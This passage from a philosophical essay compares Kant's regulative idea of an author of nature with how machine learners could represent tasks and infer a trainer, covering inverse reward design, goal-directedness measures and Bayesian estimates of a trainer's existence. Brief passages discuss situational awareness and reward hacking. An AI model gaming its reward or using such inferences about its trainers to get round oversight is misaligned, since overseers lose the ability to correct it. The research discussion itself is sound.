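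The debate about modelling people continued, for example in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (2021), a conversation published by Bensinger. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a more recent proposal that does not rely on keeping the system ignorant. The system, which is being developed by LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, is meant to predict what people and AI agents will do without having preferences about what happens. Its training leaves out all feedback about the effects of its predictions, so that it cannot learn to favour predictions with particular effects. If the design works, such a system could know a great deal about trainers and still have no goals of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that research into whether developers can instead prevent *situational awareness*, a system's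 ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, is still at an early stage.

How much a learner must assume about a trainer depends on how it represents its task. It could use a variable for what the task requires, treat the task as the work of an agent, or model a designer whose intentions explain its rewards.

### A variable for what the task requires

In *reinforcement learning*, a learner acts, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. Often it faces one of several related tasks and has to find out which one it is.

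Suppose it has two levers. In half of its tasks the red lever pays out eight times in ten and the blue lever twice in ten, and in the other half it is the other way round. The learner can work out which task it has by Bayes' rule:

*P(task | rewards so far) is proportional to P(rewards so far | task) × P(task)*

Before the learner pulls either lever, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to red being the better one. If it pulls the red lever once and gets paid, the probability rises to 0.8, and after a second payment to about 0.94. "Which lever is better" is a *task variable*, a quantity in the learner's model that stands for what the present task requires. The learner arrives at the same probabilities whether a casino owner set the payout rates or they resulted from rust.

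*VariBAD* (2019) extends this method to tasks that are too complicated to list. A neural network turns the record of the learner's moves and rewards into a probability distribution over a hidden variable, which the learner uses to choose its next move. In one test, the learner had to find a goal that was in a different place on a small grid in each task. Its search came close to the best possible without knowing where the goal was. From the third attempt at the same grid, it did as well as a program that knew the location from the start. The method requires related tasks to train on, which in practice somebody has to provide, but the hidden variable represents only the current task.

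Language models do something that looks similar. If a user types a few French words, each followed by its English translation, and then another French word, the model will usually translate it, although nothing in its network has changed. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues explained this in 2021 as a kind of Bayesian inference. On their account, each training document has a hidden theme that governs how the text continues, so the model learns to infer themes. The user's examples are evidence of a theme they share.

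Later work has complicated this Bayesian account. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained small models on regression problems, in which a model predicts a number from other numbers. Models trained on only a few different problems behaved like a Bayesian who thinks that there are no others. Models trained on many could also solve new problems, which such a Bayesian would get wrong. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues argued in 2025 that a roughly rational trade-off between accuracy and simplicity explains which of these strategies a model uses. For large language models the Bayesian account seems approximate at best, since Fabian Falck and colleagues reported in 2024 that several of them violate a consistency condition that every exact Bayesian predictor must meet.

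A learner that uses a task variable assumes that it faces one of several possible tasks, but it need not assume that the task has a purpose. For example, tomorrow's weather could be a task variable for a learner that sets the price of umbrellas. To model its tasks as purposeful, a learner needs a more specific variable, such as how often the objects in its tasks turn out to have a use.

### Treating the task as an agent's doing

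The philosopher Daniel Dennett described several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's physical makeup. In the *intentional stance*, we predict its behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" that acts on beliefs and desires, as a chess player does when she expects a computer to protect its queen. In the *design stance*, we expect a thing to do what it is meant to do, as when we rely on an alarm clock without knowing how it works.

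A learner could take the intentional stance towards whatever produces its tasks. If its puzzles get harder after it succeeds and easier after it fails, it could predict the next puzzle by supposing that something wants it to succeed about half the time. But it could predict the puzzle just as well with a rule that adds an object after each success and removes one after each failure.

Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case of the same kind. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, point out that the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. It is much simpler to say that AlphaGo's network wants to win at Go than to list its weights, the many numbers that determine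 its moves.

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation:

*P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)*

Here D is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a *device*, which responds to its inputs by some rule, averaged over many possible rules. A is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is an *agent*, averaged over possible goals. An agent usually takes one of the best steps towards its goal, but sometimes makes mistakes. The formula treats agents and devices as equally likely before any behaviour is observed.

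One test used a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions predicted its path better by a factor of more than a hundred million. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent descriptions predicted its path better by a factor of about 900. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because reaching that balloon at all was difficult.

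On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Treating the triangle as a device explains this path better if agents must keep the same goal throughout, but treating it as an agent explains the path much better if agents may change goals. The probability that the triangle is an agent therefore depends on which descriptions the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

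MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a goal predicts behaviour compared with pure chance, and leave mechanical rules out of the comparison. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. They consider every level of success that a mouse could have at getting cheese. For each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as not to build in further assumptions, and use it to predict the mouse's moves. The mouse's score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, comes from whichever of these predictions fits best:

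*MEG = average of [log p(move) − log(1/n)]*

In this formula, p(move) is the predicted probability of the move the mouse actually made, and n is the number of moves it could have made. The best prediction is that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average of log p(move) is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. A random guess gives log 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as hard to explain by chance.

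Success at an easy goal earns a lower score. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area on a small grid, the best possible behaviour scored lower for that goal, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. A system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect.

We can describe any system as having the goal of behaving exactly as it does, so a measure of goal-directedness could count everything as purposive. Kant found the same problem in Spinoza. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by deciding beforehand which outcomes a goal may concern, such as whether a mouse gets the cheese. The score then depends on that decision, and they warn that a low score may mean only that the researcher measured the wrong outcome.

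The two methods can disagree. A thermostat that always responds correctly would get the highest possible MEG for keeping the room near the chosen temperature, but the method of Orseau and colleagues would not clearly classify it as an agent or a non-agent, because a simple rule predicts its behavior as well as a goal does. A learner that applied MEG to the source of its puzzles would find out how much a goal helps to predict them. The other method would also give it a probability that the source is an agent.

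Dennett would go further, holding that a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts what it does, because there is nothing more to having them. A learner that agreed with him, and found that the stance always correctly predicts what the source of its tasks does, would have to conclude that the source is an agent.

### A designer who explains the reward

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a learner should model the person who wrote its reward. Designers cannot write down everything they want, so they give the learner a *proxy reward* that only approximates the *true reward*, which would express their wishes in every situation. A learner that simply maximises the proxy may do something in a new situation that the designer would have ruled out if she had thought of it. In *inverse reward design*, the learner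 instead treats the proxy as evidence of what she wants.

To do this, it needs an account of how she chose the proxy. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the main assumption, that a designer is likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour she truly values in the training environment. In symbols:

*P(proxy | true reward) is proportional to exp(β × true value of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)*

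The number β measures how good she is at choosing a proxy. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and the learner can infer nothing about her wishes. If it is large, she nearly always picks one of the best proxies. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the proxy which true rewards she might have had in mind. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) adapts this model for a designer who writes a separate proxy for each of several environments.

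The best-known example involves lava. In a simplified version, a designer wants a robot to cross grass and dirt by a short route. None of the training maps contains lava, so she does not think about it, and her proxy gives no penalty for crossing it. The robot initially considers it equally likely that lava is harmless and that lava would destroy it. The designer would have chosen the same proxy in either case, because it leads to the same behaviour on maps without lava. The two possibilities therefore remain equally likely after the robot takes the proxy into account.

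On a new map, a route through lava would save three steps. Suppose the robot gains 3 by crossing if lava is harmless and loses 100 if it is not. If it considers both equally likely, it would lose 48.5 on average by crossing, so it goes round. A robot that treated her proxy as exactly what she wanted would have gone straight through. But if the training maps had contained lava and her proxy had sent the robot across it, the robot could reasonably have concluded that she did not mind.

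*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method reduced *reward hacking*, in which a learner earns reward through behaviour its designer did not want. It adds that a system can ask its user about the states it is most uncertain about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly distinguishes the true reward, which the agent does not know, from a proxy that approximates it. In that paper, the proxy carries information about what the designer wants, but an agent that already knew her wishes would learn nothing more about the environment from it.

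Inverse reward design assumes much more than a task variable does, because it treats the reward as something a designer wrote with a purpose in mind. The robot is right to be careful only because a person wrote the reward and had not thought of lava. If a fault had filled in the numbers at random, there would be no intentions for the robot to infer. Engineers who build this assumption into a robot are in a better position than Reimarus was when he appealed to an intending maker, because they know that the robot has a designer. But the robot doesn't discover this from its tasks, since its model includes a designer from the start.

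### Ten objects and one locked door

Even a small assumption can help a learner, as a made-up puzzle shows. The puzzle has ten objects and one locked door. The learner has already used eight of the objects to get this far, and it has to find the one that opens the door by trying them one at a time.

If it assumes that every object has exactly one use, it will try the two unused objects first. The "exactly one" matters, because otherwise an object that has already been useful might be needed again. The learner can compare three averages:

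- If it tries all ten objects in random order, it needs (1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5 tries.
- If it tries the unused objects first and one of them opens the door, it needs (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 tries.
- If it tries the unused objects first and neither works, it has wasted two tries and needs another 4.5 on average to search the other eight, which makes 6.5.

Let *p* be the probability that one of the two unused objects opens the door. Starting with them takes 1.5*p* + 6.5(1 − *p*) tries on average. This is less than 5.5 when *p* is greater than 0.2, so the learner saves tries on average if its assumption holds more than one time in five.

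The threshold is one in five because two of the ten objects are unused, so they would include the right one that often even if earlier use had nothing to do with what opens the door. The learner therefore gains if an unused object is even slightly more likely than average to be the right one.

The system can estimate *p* by counting. If one of the unused objects opened the door in 70 of the 100 similar puzzles it has met, it can estimate *p* as 0.7 and expect to need 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 6.5 = 3 tries.

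This calculation does not include a trainer. Somebody may have designed the puzzles so that players would need every object in them, but the same pattern could have another cause. If the objects are keys that snap off in their locks, for instance, a used key can't open a second door. The learner would then be right to try the unused keys first, even if nobody intended the pattern.

A learner that treated its assumption as a fact would try the two unused objects and then stop, because it would rule out the others. In 30 of the hundred puzzles it would never get through the door. A learner that uses the assumption only to decide where to start goes on to the other eight objects. Compared with a random search, it needs one more try on average when the assumption is false and four fewer when it is true. Assuming a purpose can therefore harm inquiry here, although Kant said it never could, but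 the harm is slight as long as tries take little effort and the learner keeps looking.

A learner that modelled a designer would have one advantage over a learner that counts. If it knew how people usually make puzzles, it could expect the unused objects to matter in the very first puzzle, whereas the counting learner has to meet some puzzles first. The counting learner's figure of 70 in a hundred may still reflect the habits of puzzle-makers, as Kumar and Garrabrant would point out, even though its model doesn't identify the figure as a fact about people. Whether the counting learner could infer from its own success that it had a trainer is a separate question.

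### How close this comes to Kant's rule

Orseau et al. and MacDermott et al. start from Dennett, and inverse reward design comes from engineering. The comparison with Kant is therefore an interpretation that none of these works argues for.

Of the three ways to represent a task, treating it as if an agent had arranged it comes closest to Kant's regulative use of the idea of an author. A task variable need not involve any idea of purpose, while inverse reward design starts from a designer, which in Kant's terms means assuming one absolutely. A learner that treats its puzzle this way can infer what an object would be for if somebody had put it there to be used, and then try it on the door. It uses the idea of an arranger to decide what to do next, without asserting that there was one.

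This holds only if the learner uses the stance to guide its search. If it calculates the probability that an agent is responsible, it is treating the arranger as a hypothesis, which Kant refused to do with the author of nature. The design stance may suit the puzzle better than the intentional stance, since the learner is inferring what an object is for, not what it wants. Orseau and colleagues set the design stance aside, so their formula does not cover this case.

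Like the anatomist, the learner could do without the thought of an arranger, because it can use the estimate of *p* alone to decide where to start.

The comparison fails because only Kant's principle is meant to be indispensable. He thought every human inquirer has to keep it, however often it fails. The learner's assumption is a *prior*, a probability that it starts from, and different training would have given it a different one. Suppose it had been given puzzles full of decoys, in which one of the unused objects opened the door only one time in ten. Starting with the unused objects would then take 6 tries on average and starting with the used ones 5, so the learner should reverse its rule.

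After Guyer's objection and Darwin's theory, though, Kant's claim of necessity is hard to maintain. A biologist today who expects an unfamiliar organ to have a use also relies on a prior, based on other organs, so the learner is more like her than like the inquirer Kant described.

Unlike Kant's author of nature, a trainer is a person or company that exists at a particular time and place, so a learner could come across evidence of its trainer.

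## When success would count as evidence of a trainer

Suppose a learner tries unused objects first and finds, in puzzle after puzzle, that one of them opens the door. People who make puzzles tend to leave out objects that nobody needs, so a long run of success looks like evidence that somebody made these puzzles. If so, the learner may be unable to benefit from assuming that objects have purposes while staying neutral about whether there is a trainer.

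Hamid raises the same difficulty for Kant. If theism supplied specific hypotheses for research, he argues, a scientist who included theism among her hypotheses would have to count the success of her theory as evidence for theism. He thinks Kant should want to avoid this result, and credits Allen Wood with making a similar charge in 1978. Kant seems to face a dilemma. If the idea of an author tells inquirers what to look for, their discoveries support the author's existence. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how the idea is useful.

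Kant knew that success affects people in this way. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he says that people who study nature by looking for purposes find some they would otherwise have missed, and that these discoveries strengthen their belief in an author until they cannot resist it (A623–624/B651–652). But he says only that the discoveries confirm the legitimacy of the idea (A699/B727), and in §75 of the *Critique of Judgment* he denies that even a complete account of nature's purposes would prove that an intelligent being exists.

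A method's success isn't always evidence for the picture it uses. A navigator can find her position by treating the stars as points on a huge sphere that turns around the earth. Her safe arrival is no evidence for the sphere, because the method works equally well whether or not the sphere exists. Likewise, the learner's success is evidence of a trainer only if it is more likely with a trainer than without one.

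Hamid's argument needs the same qualification. Suppose a driver's theory is that her battery is flat and her neighbour is Welsh. When the car fails to start, the theory as a whole becomes more likely, but only because a flat battery has become more likely. Likewise, a scientist's success supports the theism in her theory only if that success was more likely given theism than without it.

### A trainer at one in ten

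Let D be "a trainer exists" and Q be "the tasks have purposive structure", which for the puzzles means that objects generally turn out to be needed. The numbers here are invented. The learner starts by giving D a probability of 0.10. It considers Q 0.90 likely if there is a trainer and 0.30 likely if there isn't. When it learns Q, Bayes' rule gives:

*P(D | Q) = (0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25*

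In a hypothetical group of a hundred learners, ten have trainers, and nine of those ten get purposive tasks. Of the ninety without trainers, 27 also get purposive tasks. So of the 36 learners with purposive tasks, nine have trainers.

So the objection is right that success can be evidence of a trainer. The strength of that evidence depends largely on the figure of 0.30, which combines all the ways purposive tasks could arise without a trainer. Suppose that if nobody chose the tasks, there is a one in four chance that the objects are keys that snap off in their locks. The probability of Q is 0.90 if they are such keys and 0.10 otherwise, which gives a weighted average of 0.30.

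When the learner finds out that Q is true, the probability that it has snapping keys and no trainer rises from about 0.23 to 0.56. A trainer also becomes more likely, but snapping keys without a trainer are now more than twice as likely. A learner that had never thought of snapping keys would use 0.10 instead of 0.30, and would raise the probability of D to 0.50. Defenders of the design argument before Darwin were in a similar position, because they did not know about one of the alternatives.

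If the learner already knows that its keys snap, regardless of who or what supplied them, the probability of Q may be 0.90 with or without a trainer. If so, the probability of D stays at 0.10 however well the rule works.

In the first calculation, learning Q tripled the odds of a trainer, from 1:9 to 1:3. The odds do not triple again with each new puzzle, because the puzzles come from the same source and so are not independent evidence about it. If they did, five puzzles would bring D to about 0.96. Once the learner knows that its puzzles have purposive structure, it expects the next success whether they come from a trainer or from snapping keys. A long run of successes makes it surer of Q, but if Q is all it learns, D cannot rise above 0.25. If it were only 80% sure of Q, D would be about 0.20.

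A learner without D among its hypotheses cannot update the probability of D. It may record only that an unused object opened the door in 70 of 100 puzzles, and use this figure to decide where to start. It therefore cannot conclude that it has a trainer, but its records still contain the evidence. An engineer who read them could draw that conclusion, and so could the learner if it later acquired D. The learner could then raise the probability of D from 0.10 to 0.25 without seeing another puzzle.

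### When it pays to suppose a trainer

So far the learner gains nothing by including D, because it can work out from Q alone which objects to try. Including D could help if the presence of a trainer also made something other than useful objects likely.

Suppose the learner discovers that it can avoid a puzzle by squeezing through a gap beside the door, and the next puzzle has no gap. A trainer who wanted the learner to use the objects might well have closed it. Let the probability of this be 0.60 if there is a trainer and 0.02 if there isn't. Starting from 0.25, the probability of a trainer rises to about 0.91:

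*(0.60 × 0.25) / (0.60 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 0.75) = 0.15 / 0.165 ≈ 0.91*

The learner then finds that it can climb over a wall. If trainers are as likely to raise walls as to close gaps, the learner should put the probability of a higher wall next time at about 0.55 and keep practising with the objects. A learner that had only counted gaps would have no reason to expect anything about walls.

The learner could get the same benefit from the rule "shortcuts don't last", which does not mention a trainer. But if new puzzles also stopped arriving at weekends, and their instructions contained spelling mistakes, it would need a separate rule for each pattern, whereas a trainer who works on weekdays and types carelessly would explain them all. The learner would then probably predict its tasks better if its model included a trainer. A developer who wanted to keep people out of that model would have to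 accept worse predictions.

### Why Kant can resist this for God

Kant would not accept the calculation if D meant "nature has an author". In §75 he says "probabilities are quite irrelevant here" (5:400). This fits his argument in §90 that evidence makes a conclusion probable only if more evidence of the same kind could make it certain.

Kant also argues that students of nature look for the causes of events, such as a change in a thing's state. He thinks people who ask what caused matter to exist at all have left the study of nature for speculation (A635/B663). Even if we allowed them to reason from effects to a cause beyond experience, he says, they would need the greatest of all possible effects as evidence for a supreme being, and we never experience such an effect (A637/B665).

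But on the same page he allows that the design argument might add weight to other proofs of God, if there were any. It is hard to see how it could do this if observations of nature had no bearing on whether God exists. Perhaps he means only that the argument makes people more receptive, since he then says that it prepares the understanding for theology.

Many philosophers would reject Kant's restriction on probability. They use probabilities to express how confident someone is, and a person can be more or less confident about God even if no experience could settle the matter. But they still need a value for P(Q | D), and for God that value is hard to find. People who argue from the constants of physics face the same problem. In 2024 Donahue discussed the objection that nobody can tell how likely God would be to design a universe with such constants. He denies that the argument can do without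 a claim about this probability, or that its defenders can simply define God as a being who intends to make such a universe. He thinks they can meet the objection by arguing that the probability is not terribly low.

### Why the same answer fails for a trainer

A trainer is a finite cause within the world. She chose certain tasks at certain times, and people could in principle watch her choose them, read her notes or ask her about her choices. Evidence from the tasks is therefore part of a body of evidence that could be completed, as Kant's condition requires. Kant also says that reason needs no special critique in its empirical use, because experience continually tests its principles (A710–711/B738–739). Experience can test a mistaken conclusion about a trainer in the same way.

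The learner can infer a trainer even if the design argument supports only an architect, because a trainer need only arrange existing materials. She can build puzzles from objects that somebody else designed, in a simulated room whose laws of motion she does not understand. The learner has to explain only why these ten objects are in this room, and an architect could have put them there.

Kant's hexagon in the sand is a better comparison for the learner than his tree, because there are trainers, just as there are people who draw hexagons.

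A defender of neutrality might object that the trainer never appears in the learner's world, which may contain only doors, keys and levers. Kant did not discuss such a case, but he thought we can know of a magnetic matter from its effect on iron filings. If he was right, a learner could know of a trainer from changes in its tasks. Even if it never perceived her, it could investigate the causes that connect her to what it does perceive.

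### Simulated people and their makers

Philosophers have discussed a case between God and a trainer, in which somebody runs our whole world on a computer. In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations like ours survive long enough to simulate people like us, almost none that could do it want to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom put the probability that we live in a simulation at around 20%.

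Bostrom's simulation argument starts from what computers might be able to do, not from purposes in nature, so it is not a design argument. But it assigns a probability to our world having a maker. One objection is that if we were in a simulation, we could know nothing about the reality outside it. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* answers that we could still know some conditional facts, for instance that if we live in a simulation, the reality outside permits simulations and contains at least one.

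According to *An Australian philosopher's fascinating argument against God*, David Chalmers thinks that apparent design in the world might point to a natural being one level of reality below ours instead of to God. In Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, he suggests that our simulator "might just be a teenage hacker in the next universe up". Mizrahi similarly objects to design arguments from the constants of physics in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Simulation Hypothesis*, arguing that if our world could be a simulation, even good evidence of a designer is not good evidence of a supernatural one with immense power and knowledge. *Simulations all the way up!* goes further and argues that the constants should lead atheists to believe in a simulation.

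These arguments support Kant's view that evidence of design leads at most to a limited maker. In *Theological Implications of the Simulation Argument*, Steinhart (2010) argues from simulators to God, but he needs more than design to get there. He reasons that if a deeper universe simulates ours, a still deeper one probably simulates that, and so on without end. To explain why there is any such series at all, he posits an infinite computer, which he identifies with God. He takes this step from Leibniz's version of the cosmological argument and says so openly, unlike the defenders of design whom Kant criticised.

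*We are probably not Sims* objects that statistical arguments for a simulated world neglect Ockham's razor, the rule that we should not assume more than we need, and overlook alternatives to both a simulation and a basic reality. A learner that forgets about snapping keys likewise overlooks an alternative in its calculation. The article adds that nobody could simulate a cosmos like ours in fine detail inside our universe, so the simulators' universe would have to be very different in size. We would then know little about what its inhabitants are likely to build.

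Some claims about simulators do make further predictions. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* discusses Chalmers's suggestion that simulators might save money by making only the Earth, if they were interested only in our lives. They might then fill the sky with patterns of light that look like stars and galaxies. This resembles the learner's closed gap, because someone who supposes such a simulator expects something she would not expect from an orderly world alone.

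None of these works is about machine learners. If their arguments apply to one, the learner is better placed to judge whether it has a trainer than people are to judge whether they have a simulator. Trainers certainly exist, and somebody can count how often their puzzles need every object, but nobody has a similar record for the makers of universes.

### A learner that has never met an artisan

A learner may not have that record. Suppose it has met only doors, keys and levers, and never anything that makes things according to a plan. It cannot reason as the man on the beach did, because it knows of nobody who draws hexagons.

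The learner has no basis for the figure of 0.90. If trainers liked to fill their puzzles with decoys, the probability of Q given a trainer might be only 0.05, and learning Q would lower D from 0.10 to about 0.02. If trainers always made every object useful, D would rise to about 0.27. A learner that knows nothing about trainers therefore cannot tell whether its success is evidence for or against a trainer, though it can still use Q to choose which object to try.

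The learner could acquire the analogy in several ways. Its developers could build a designer into its model, as in inverse reward design. It could read about people who make things, as a system trained on a large amount of human writing will have done. It could also learn from its own case. If it stacks boxes to reach a ledge, and has a model of itself doing so, it knows of one case in which a plan produced an arrangement. Hume and Kant thought that we too know understanding and will from our own case. So a developer who wanted to withhold the analogy would probably have to keep both people and the learner itself out of the learner's model. This is an inference from Kant's account of analogy, and nobody seems to have tested it.

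### What the tasks leave open about a trainer

If the learner does conclude that it has a trainer, Kant's limits on what we can infer about an architect still apply to what it can learn from Q. Suppose the initial 0.10 for D consists of 0.06 for a single trainer and 0.04 for a team, and both are equally likely to produce purposive tasks. After the learner finds out that Q is true, these figures rise to 0.15 and 0.10. A single trainer is still one and a half times as likely as a team, so Q doesn't help the learner choose between them. Similarly, Everett (2010) argues in *An Argument for Humean Creationism* that our world probably does have one or more makers, but that they are imperfect beings much like ourselves.

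The learner also cannot infer its trainer's ability from the quality of the puzzles. She may have copied them, as Hume's carpenter copied his ship, or used a program to generate thousands and keep those whose solutions need every object. She may not even be able to solve them herself. For example, anyone with a calculator can multiply two large prime numbers and ask a learner to recover them from the product, which is far harder.

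The learner also can't tell from the tasks what its trainer ultimately wants. It may infer that a key is there to open a door, but she could want doors opened to amuse children, to compare several learners or to train a robot for warehouse work. In his lectures on religion, Kant called it presumptuous to say exactly what God's end was in producing a particular thing (28:1069). A learner would be equally presumptuous to decide its trainer's ultimate aim from a few rooms and keys.

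Kant thought that no study of nature could remove these limits on what we can infer about God. A learner asking about its trainer faces them only when it reasons from the purposive structure of its tasks. It may also have other evidence. Two styles of instruction might suggest two people, and a document might state the project's aim. The learner should leave such questions open until it has evidence that bears on them, but it need not treat them as unanswerable.

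### Lazy and perverted reason in a learner

Kant's warnings about misusing the idea of an author also apply to a learner that thinks it has a trainer, even if it does have one.

Suppose one of its levers opens a gate on some days and not on others. If the learner puts this down to the trainer's wishes and stops investigating, it is guilty of lazy reason. The lever may work only when a lamp is lit, and the learner could find this out by trying the lever with the lamp on and off. The trainer may have set it up that way, but even if the learner knew that she was responsible for the lever's behavior, it would still need to find out about the lamp to know when the lever opens the gate.

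Perverted reason would be more harmful, because the learner would treat its own guesses as evidence. It might decide that its trainer wants it to collect red objects, classify every red object as useful even where the results are unclear, and then cite those objects as further evidence of a trainer who likes red. Counting the same evidence twice has a similar effect. In the first calculation, Q raised the probability of D from 0.10 to 0.25. If the learner used Q again as new evidence, the probability would rise to 0.50, although the learner had observed nothing more.

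To avoid this, the learner has to record its observations separately from its interpretations of them. It can use the idea of a trainer to choose its next experiment, and it can count the result as evidence about her if it would have recorded the same result without assuming that she exists.

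## Whether the assumption stays an assumption in practice

Observations may be hard to separate from interpretations in practice. Kant thought that the idea of an author of nature keeps looking like knowledge of a real thing, no matter how well we understand that it is only a guide.

### An illusion that survives exposure

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant distinguishes logical illusion, which comes from inattention and disappears once we notice the fallacy, from *transcendental* illusion, which remains even after we recognize it as an illusion (A296–298/B353–355). His example of the second kind is the impression that the world must have had a beginning in time. We need certain rules to connect our concepts, and we mistake this need for a necessity in things. Kant compares this to the way the rising moon looks larger even to an astronomer, who knows that it is not.

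The astronomer seems safe from being fooled, but Kant adds that the illusion will keep drawing reason into "momentary aberrations" that need correcting every time. He therefore claims both that the false appearance never goes away and that people who know it is false still sometimes fall for it.

In a note elsewhere in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A583/B611), Kant describes how this happens with the idea of God. We first turn the idea of a most real being into an object, then hypostatise it, and finally personify it. The last step seems natural because our own understanding gives experience its unity, so the unity of everything seems to lie in a supreme understanding. Kant thinks we notice too easily that we made the idea up for it to persuade us by itself. We accept it because we are also looking for a place where the series of causes can stop.

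Psychologists can test only part of Kant's account. He derives the illusion from the principles of reason and distinguishes it from optical illusions (A295/B352), whereas psychologists ask people about trees and mountains. But if it is as natural as he says to slide from "as if for a purpose" to "somebody made it", we should find traces of the slide in people who deny that anybody made these things.

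### Infants and a jumping circle

Human beings seem to use purposes to predict events before they can talk. In 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues showed 12-month-old infants a cartoon in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. They repeated the cartoon until the infants lost interest, and then took the barrier away. The small circle now either made the same jump over nothing or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. Psychologists usually take longer looking as a sign that infants did not expect what they saw. Infants who had first watched the same jump with the barrier standing where it blocked nothing did not look longer at the jump afterwards.

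A 1999 follow-up, with "the perception of 'pure reason' in infancy" in its title, found the same pattern in infants at nine months but not at six. The nine-month-olds showed it even when the moving figure gave no other sign of being alive.

Gergely and Csibra think infants need only consider where the figure ends up and what stands in its way, and assume that it takes an efficient route. They call this the *teleological stance*, and it does not involve thinking about what the figure wants or believes. Other psychologists, including Deborah Kelemen, think that reasoning about purposes grows out of attributing intentions to agents.

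The cartoon can't settle this dispute. If the barrier had gone but the circle hadn't noticed, jumping would be sensible. An infant who finds the jump odd may assume that the circle can see the clear floor, or she may not consider what it sees. She would look equally long in either case. To separate the two accounts, experimenters need an agent with a false belief. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds expected a person to reach for a toy where she wrongly believed it to be. Attempts to repeat findings of this kind have had mixed results.

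Infants' copying of other people is similarly hard to interpret. In 2002 Gergely and two other colleagues showed 14-month-olds a woman switching on a lamp with her forehead. When her hands were free, 9 of 13 infants later used their own heads. When she was holding a blanket around her, only 3 of 14 did. The researchers concluded that infants copy a strange method if the person seems to have chosen it for a reason. Miriam Beisert and colleagues argued in 2012 that the blanket may have distracted the infants from what she was doing with her head.

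If Gergely and Csibra are right, people can, from their first year of life, rely on purposes without supposing a mind, and nothing forces them to go on to suppose one. But the infants were watching figures that moved towards something, whereas Kant was concerned with adults who look at a honeycomb or a mountain range and think of an author.

### Scientists in a hurry

Physical scientists reject the idea that trees or rivers exist for a purpose, at least when they have time to think. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston asked physicists, chemists and geologists to judge explanations true or false, including false purpose explanations such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Some had as long as they liked, and others had 3.2 seconds per sentence. The hurried scientists' acceptance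 rate for false purpose explanations was 14 percentage points higher, but their error rate on the other sentences was only 3 points higher. Humanities professors and students also accepted more false purpose explanations when hurried. The researchers concluded that people by default explain things in terms of purpose, and that scientific training teaches them to suppress this habit but does not remove it.

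This looks a lot like Kant's illusion. But the scientists had grown up in a country where talk of a creator is common, so they might have learned the habit. Rottman, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, therefore repeated the experiment with 105 students in Beijing. The hurried group had 5.3 seconds per sentence. On average, the students rated their belief in gods at 1.81 on a scale from 1 to 5. Hurrying again raised acceptance of false purpose explanations, by 14 points, compared with 6 points for errors on the other sentences.

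The difference between 14 and 6 was barely statistically significant (p = 0.041). Students who knew more biology and geology accepted fewer false purposes. But students who were better at suppressing automatic responses, as measured by a colour-naming task, did no better than the rest. This is some evidence against the view that people hold back a belief in purposes by effort. Rottman and colleagues mention a successful replication in Ireland and an unpublished attempt of their own that failed.

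In *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022) raised a more serious criticism. Researchers who use this method usually exclude participants who make too many errors or answer too slowly. In the paper's first study, the usual rules excluded 62 of the 162 people who had to hurry but only 11 of the 111 who didn't. The people who remained were better than those excluded at resisting tempting wrong answers to puzzles. The hurried and unhurried groups may therefore have differed in more than the time they had.

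Roberts and colleagues also compared false purpose explanations with ordinary falsehoods, such as the claim that houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark. Hurrying people raised their acceptance of the purpose explanations from 38% to 55%, and of the ordinary falsehoods from 5% to 14%. The first rise is larger in percentage points, but the second is larger in standard deviations (1.03 against 0.79) because people differ much less in how many ordinary falsehoods they accept. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study, with 250 students, and concluded that haste makes people accept false statements in general. They also found that unhurried people took about four and a half seconds to judge a purpose explanation whether they accepted or rejected it, although rejecting it should take longer if it requires effort.

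Either points or standard deviations could be the better measure here, but with either one, the experiment no longer clearly shows that people have a hidden belief in purposes. The most telling result may be that the people who had all the time they wanted still accepted 38% of the false purposes. They did so quite openly, though some may have meant only that trees produce oxygen and animals need it.

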